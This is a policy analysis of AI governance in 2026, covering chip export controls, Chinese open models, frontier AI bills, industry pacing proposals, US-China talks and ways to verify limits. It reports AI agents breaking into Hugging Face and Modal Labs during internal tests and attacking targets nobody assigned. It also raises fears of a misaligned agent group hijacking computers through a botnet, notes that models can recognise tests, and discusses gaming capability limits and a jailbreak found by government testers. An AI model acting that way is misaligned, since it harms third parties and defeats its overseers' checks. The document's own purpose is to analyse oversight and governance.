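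SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If they were all H100s, each using about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, that would be about a million chips. Even if the estimate is several times too high, a lot of computing power has got past the export controls.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how slowly enforcement can move. The Commerce Department began investigating a possible diversion of chips in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, American agents inspected its site, and the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. In November 2026 House Democrats were still asking whether anyone had halted or transferred the inquiry. The Justice Department's statement on the case didn't allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.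 *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that he hadn't known of chips going to China through Megaspeed.

Chip rentals are harder to police than chip sales. An inspector can count the chips in a building in Malaysia but can't tell by looking at them whether the customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. The cloud company has to find out who its customers are and who owns them, but it loses business if it asks too many questions.

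### Do the controls slow China down?

The best evidence that the controls hurt comes from Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The large gap in computing power between the two countries fits this account.

Yet leading Chinese models stay within months of American ones. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 12 November, senators cited estimates of six to nine months. Nobody knows how long the lag would be without chip controls, and the answer depends partly on how Chinese companies respond to them. CNAS, which wants action against distillation, lists smuggling, renting chips abroad, making chips at home, industrial espionage and distillation as ways around the chip shortage. Distillation is especially useful to a developer with few chips because the American company's computers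 generate the answers. So the chip controls probably increase demand for the copying that the April memorandum was meant to reduce. IAPS wants the White House to address the two problems together.

The other worry is that China will learn to manage without American chips. In an article for investors, *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) argues that the controls may be helping Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, in a way that subsidies never could. Nvidia's Huang, whose company wants to sell to China, called the controls a failure in 2025 for much the same reason.

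This argument is stronger for the 2030s than for today. Huawei can't make enough chips to supply the customers it already has, and separate controls on chipmaking equipment make it hard to expand production. Sales to a captive market can pay for better factories, but these take years to build. Washington therefore gains a lead now but risks facing a more independent competitor later, and whether that risk is worth taking depends on how it uses the time before then.

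### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own, covering 23 AI technologies. "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the list includes technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. An exporter would need a licence to deploy a restricted model on computers overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

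The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. It therefore wouldn't affect copies of Qwen and DeepSeek that people have already downloaded, but it could give Beijing a say over future versions. According to "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" (ChinaTalk, October 2026), companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, even though the final list has not yet taken effect. It is too early for evidence of the rules' effects.

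The exemption makes sense if Beijing wants foreigners to keep building on Chinese models while its newest methods stay at home. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described China's open-source approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Restricting new releases too much would undermine that strategy, because users who can't count on the next version may choose another supplier. Officials might also use a simplified licence as a safety check by asking what a model like GLM-5.3 can do before its weights go online, though nobody has reported that they plan to.

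### Testing models before release

The American government defends itself against weakly guarded models mainly by testing them. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, tests Chinese models after their release and can warn buyers about them. The government can intervene earlier with American models. Hashim and colleagues describe the Trump administration's approach as, in effect, approval before release. The government also restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch in June, and the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

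Governments do much of this work out of public view. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. The White House has had public fights with one of the companies whose models the centre tests, and a political office could press testers to go easy on a favoured developer or hard on an unpopular one. If the standards are secret, outsiders can't tell whether it has. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the executive order on frontier AI, calls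 for giving the public verifiable evidence so that people don't have to take institutions on faith.

British testing depends on developers' cooperation, and AISI has no power to stop a release. But its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 shows that government testers can find weaknesses a developer has missed.

### What the House committees want

A government that tests a model after its developer has published the weights can't recall it. Export law doesn't help much either. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule requiring licences to export the most powerful closed weights, but it exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, days before companies had to comply. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints. The last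 chokepoint a model's developer controls is the moment before publication, and GLM-5.3's developer was Chinese.

The November report on Chinese open models by two House committees therefore concentrates on American users. Smalley counts twelve recommendations, including these:

- Start an American initiative to build open-weight models.
- Set a standard for tracing where a model came from, and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.
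- Bar Chinese models from work on federal contracts and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- Test Chinese models systematically.

The Trump administration is considering requiring companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. It hopes this will discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

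A bill of materials would have shown Cursor's users that its main model was built on one from Moonshot. It would also let a power company check quickly whether it is exposed when researchers find a hidden fault in a model. A ban in sensitive systems gives more protection against such faults, but it requires replacing software that works.

But these measures protect Americans only from the Chinese models they use themselves. Rules for federal contractors won't stop a gang from attacking a hospital with GLM-5.3. If a ban or the embarrassment of disclosing its use also keeps the hospital's security team from using the model, the attackers will have a tool that the defenders lack. Smaller firms would suffer most, because they chose these models for their price. The committees acknowledge that the United States has no open model that competes on both price and performance.

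### Three bills for frontier developers

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
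|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, as a discussion draft | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Condition for release | Model meets government safety standards | Government approves the model | No binding federal safety standards |
| Republican sponsor | One | None | None |

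The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of these measures. It covers models used only inside a company, which matters because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. OpenAI would then have to pay for Hugging Face's losses, which is the standard economic remedy for a hazard externality. Under the Act, CAISI could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or require people to stay in charge of AI research. These powers come close to the common rule in Gan's model, but only for developers subject to American law.

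The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If the president signed it in January 2027, those measures would apply from July 2028. AISI has found that open models trail closed models by four to seven months in hacking. At that lag, open models would match the closed models of January 2027 about a year before the measures took effect.

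All three bills would let states keep stronger laws, which is a change from the original FRONTIER Act of July. That version's Republican sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, who led it, hasn't formally joined the new version.

Developers are trying to shape the outcome. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, examines a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October. Hashim calls it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release harder to stop legally than it is today. Anthropic has asked for tough rules on chips and distillation, which would mostly constrain its competitors, so its preference for lighter rules on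 frontier developers deserves some suspicion.

### Supporting national champions

Many American critics of Chinese open models want the government to help build better American ones. The chairmen of the two House committees asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to have agencies use their products. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers software developers many companies' models, were all Chinese.

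Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) supports the same policy on safety grounds, arguing that if people are going to download open models anyway, it is better that they download safer ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a "safe harbor" that would legally shield developers of open models.

A good American model could reduce the dependence on China that worries the committees, and a company that switched to it might be better protected against hijacking. The model would do little about deliberate misuse, because a criminal can keep using GLM-5.3 or remove the American model's refusals. A legal shield could make misuse worse if it protected developers who hadn't tested what their models can do after retraining. The government could instead require developers to run such tests in exchange for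 its computing time.

Subsidies may also speed up the race. Federal computing would let more companies compete near the frontier, and in Gan's model the total danger rises with the number of racing developers. Guaranteed government customers make winning more valuable. The House committees say that Chinese developers cover heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, and cite this as a reason for American support. Chinese officials can cite American support to justify their own subsidies.

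There is a stronger case that protection from copying would slow AI development. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a more secure lead can take more precautions. American developers would get that benefit only to the extent that they worry about Chinese competitors rather than one another.

### States caught in between

The chip rule of 19 November added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the places where covered data-centre chips need a licence, because American officials saw an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Data centres in these countries now have to satisfy the US government about their customers. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The day after it took effect, Trump said the United States wouldn't let data centres move abroad, because China would end up with them,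 and threatened "tremendous penalties". He gave no details, which makes it hard for governments such as Indonesia's and Brazil's to plan.

Singapore depends on both the United States and China for AI. It needs American permission for the best chips, and it built its model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, whose future versions may need a Chinese licence. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the possible loss of open models as a problem of AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI without depending on foreign decisions.

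## Can rival developers and states hold each other to common limits?

A government's laws bind only the developers within its jurisdiction, and a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. During 2026, employees and chief executives of rival American companies began asking for limits that would apply to all of them, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI risks. By early December these efforts had produced a promise of audits, a communication channel and several proposals, but no agreed limit on how capable a model may be or how fast a developer may advance.

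### The pacing letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do AI research themselves. The tools would be for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026), and the signatories didn't ask for one yet.

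A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked a second company, Modal Labs. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

IFP, a Washington think tank, breaks the letter's reasoning into three claims: developers are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good response. The letter gives no specific evidence for any of these claims, but IFP found some for the first. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and the evaluator METR projects in a simple forecast that over 99 percent of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. It was less clear whether automation was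 already speeding up progress. Anthropic's tests suggested that it was, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August.

IFP also complains that "pacing" could mean almost anything, and suggests a narrower definition. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. A developer that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and researchers to safety work, new applications or serving customers. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

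### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped to build its successors, and in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of agents had attacked targets nobody had given them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

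The plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
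3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, says that embedded evaluators have started work there. The essay also outlines a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves itself without people, and rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

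Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September plan. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A leader has more to gain from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position, though it also gives up more if the others don't follow.

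### What the companies signed

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord commits each company to four layers of control and audit:

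1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep the model from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
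4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The accord sets no limit on speed or capability and no penalty for breaking a promise, though Trump called it "morally binding". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text as saying only that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

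The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company with modest controls that work could pass more easily than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail. The reports go to the company's own board. None of the four layers includes a way to share them with competitors, who would need them to know whether everyone was keeping to the deal.

The board committee addresses a real weakness, since the accord would let a safety team go to the board if executives dismissed its warnings. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

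### A ceiling measured in perplexity

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed the kind of limit that the accord lacks. According to "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (The Next Web, November 2026), they want developers to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

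Such a limit needs a metric, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, the penalty for each token in training, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. If *p* is always 10 percent, perplexity is 10, as though the model were guessing at random among ten tokens. If *p* is always 20 percent, perplexity is 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

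The measure takes little computation and needs no human graders. It falls fairly predictably as developers train with more computing power, so a developer could estimate before a training run whether the model would cross the limit.

Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who led a well-known 2020 study of that regularity, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026), he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

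DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment illustrates the first and last of these objections. Reinforcement learning made the model much better at mathematics by rewarding correct answers rather than good predictions of ordinary text. A perplexity limit could miss most of such a gain, so reinforcement learning would give developers an obvious way around it.

Developers could easily game a limit on test scores because it would give them a reason to make their models look worse. They normally want high scores, which require a better model or cheating. Under a limit, a little extra training could make a model predict the test text badly while keeping its other skills.

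Perplexity is also a poor guide to how far a model exceeds people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that even small language models predicted the next token in ordinary text better than people did. By this measure, AI passed people years before it could run a cyberattack. Perplexity might still serve as one of several warning signs, but it would miss too much as the only limit.

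### Antitrust law

An agreement between American developers to observe common limits might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and executives who break it can go to prison. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for a better product and the companies would face less pressure to cut prices. A court might therefore treat the agreement as an ordinary cartel.

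Good intentions may not protect developers that agree on common limits from antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the defence, in effect saying that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous. Approval from the president wouldn't necessarily protect the developers either, because the court held in 1940 that informal encouragement from officials doesn't make a cartel legal.

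Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the mere possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies from cooperating. Some of the cooperation Felstead considers seems fairly safe legally, such as reporting accidents or testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. An agreement to pause development at a certain danger threshold is much riskier legally because it directly restricts what the companies produce.

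Felstead proposes new legislation or official guidance telling companies what they may do. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, October 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and suggested a different structure for safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, since a broad exemption could also cover talks about prices or customers. A narrow exemption could cover only talks about safety limits and require a government official to attend every meeting.

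A compulsory speed limit, like those in Amodei's November outline, would avoid most of the problem because companies bound by the same law don't need an agreement with each other. His limits would still require Congress to act, and foreign developers could ignore them unless they did business in the United States.

### Who would a limit hold back?

Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. That risk depends partly on the kind of limit. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, while a speed limit that applies equally to everyone keeps developers in the same order. Audits and embedded evaluators favour large companies under either limit, because a small developer has less revenue to pay for them.

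The same difference matters between countries. No Chinese developer signed the accord, and neither did Mistral. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones and slow to half speed on their own. If Chinese developers continue at their old speed, the lead disappears after a year, and the Americans have delayed their own progress by six months. If the Americans slow to a quarter speed instead, the lead disappears after eight months, and the delay is still six months. However much they slow down, the Americans can't delay their progress by more than their lead without falling behind.

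Amodei hopes that pacing could provide "an extra year or two". Estimates of the American lead over Chinese developers range from four to nine months, so American developers probably could not delay that long on their own and stay ahead. They might be able to delay for somewhat longer than their current lead, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down too. Export controls could also widen the lead, which helps explain why Amodei wants to keep them.

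If both countries slowed to half speed, Chinese developers would need a year instead of six months to reach today's American level. If both countries instead accepted a ceiling at that level, Chinese developers would catch up in six months. The United States therefore has reason to prefer a speed limit, and China a ceiling.

Amodei promises that pacing wouldn't sacrifice America's lead, but the law professor Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib thinks the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. American chips give Washington some power to do this. But the threat helps Washington bargain only if it would lift the pressure in return, and Amodei wants to maintain export controls even while pursuing cooperation.

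### Washington and Beijing

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to the White House's official record of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing didn't immediately comment, although Xi said that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). The United States also announced a regular dialogue about AI, Axios reports in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026).

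The channel could be useful in a crisis. If an American developer's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick, credible explanation could prevent retaliation. But the channel only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The channel also wouldn't oblige either country to prevent such incidents.

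Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the accounts of what they agreed differ.

| Who described the talks | What they said | Form |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | The two countries need some "joint guardrails" | Remark, without details |
| US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Remark, absent from the written statements |
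| Chinese government | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | China's own account of the talks |

"The AI arms race has a new front" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports Trump's remark and China's account, and "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI" (Voice of America, November 2026) reports Bessent's account. The three accounts are compatible, but no published text commits both countries to any of them. "Human control" could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a person can switch the system off.

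The United States and China have been more precise before. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written summaries. Bessent's version would cover much more, so the lack of a text matters more.

China has its own plans for international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. On that view, a limit on capability that two or three leading countries negotiated might look like another way to keep everyone else behind.

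### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, warning that it might soon improve itself without human direction. "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

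The G20 includes the United States and China, as well as countries such as Brazil and Indonesia that depend on both for AI. But its declarations aren't legally binding, and because it works by consensus, its most cautious or most ambitious member could weaken the text. "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so the law may have to wait if the talks drag on.

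Rival states and developers have signed joint agreements at earlier AI summits, but signing does not guarantee that they will follow through. In 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risk of catastrophic harm from AI. In Paris in February 2025 China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Zhipu (Z.ai) and Mistral were among the companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but neither had done so by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's index.

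### Checking a limit

A government that agreed to a limit would want to know whether its rival was complying. Each of the main ways of checking would miss something, and most could reveal information the developer or its government wants to keep secret.

| Method | What it could show | What it would miss | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing power someone has | Undeclared chips and better training methods | Where to aim an attack |
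| Inspecting data centres | What the declared machines are doing | Hidden sites and disguised training | Network and hardware designs |
| Reporting internal models | What a developer has but hasn't released | Models and results it conceals | Training methods and plans |
| Shared tests | Whether a model exceeds a limit | Skills the tests don't cover or the model hides | Dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards |

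Counting chips is the easiest way to verify limits because only a few factories can make the best ones. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a company declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them, inspectors who check 300 have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But sampling can't find undeclared chips, such as those that have reached China despite export controls.

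A limit on chips also weakens over time. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years from now a developer could do with the same chips what would take eight times as many today. To hold capabilities steady, negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit and agree on how much training methods had improved.

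Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more from the traffic between its chips. Training a large model usually links thousands of chips, which produces a different pattern of traffic from answering customers' queries. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because much of that training consists of generating answers.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a more precise check. Each chip would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model weights it was using. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that matched them. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training to confirm the records were genuine. A fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but repeating part of the training might expose data or methods unless it happened on a computer both sides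 trusted.

Much of this technology isn't ready. IFP recommends that CAISI and the industry form a consortium to develop it, test it on real hardware and build one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants the US government to use the new dialogue with China to prepare for verification, and intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing power without China's cooperation. Until such tools exist, a treaty would have to rely mostly on espionage and trust.

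Reports on internal models matter because hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Embedded evaluators could check those reports. Amodei compares these evaluators to supervisors inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers that invited evaluators lack, and they don't always use those powers. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

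Placing foreign evaluators inside a developer would be harder still. A 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles offers a partial precedent. Under it, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. They could do this by watching the gates because a missile is too large to leave any other way, whereas a trained model can be carried out on a portable drive.

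Shared tests measure a model's abilities directly, so they would also detect progress from better methods, but their results are often ambiguous. Kimi K3's lag varied widely between hacking tests, so two governments could each choose the result that suited them. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a developer could submit a weakened version and keep the stronger one.

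### Inspecting without giving away secrets

An evaluator with an employee's access has the same opportunities to steal as Linwei Ding had at Google. If a Chinese inspector could examine OpenAI's training system, or an American one DeepSeek's, the company inspected would have to assume that its methods had reached a competitor. Inspection also creates a risk of sabotage, because an inspector who learns how a data centre gets its power and cooling can work out how to disable it.

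Besides keeping evaluators on the developer's own machines, governments can share conclusions instead of raw results. For a similar problem in nuclear inspection, experts from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked from 1996 to 2002 on equipment that could measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only whether the plutonium passed, without revealing the design of the weapon it came from. The difficulty was convincing each side that nobody had tampered with the equipment.

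An equivalent for AI could run agreed tests inside the developer's data centre and report only whether the model was under the limit. Both countries would need to trust the chips and software that ran the tests. China's internet regulator has summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors, so Beijing would probably not accept an American device, and Washington would have similar doubts about one from Huawei.
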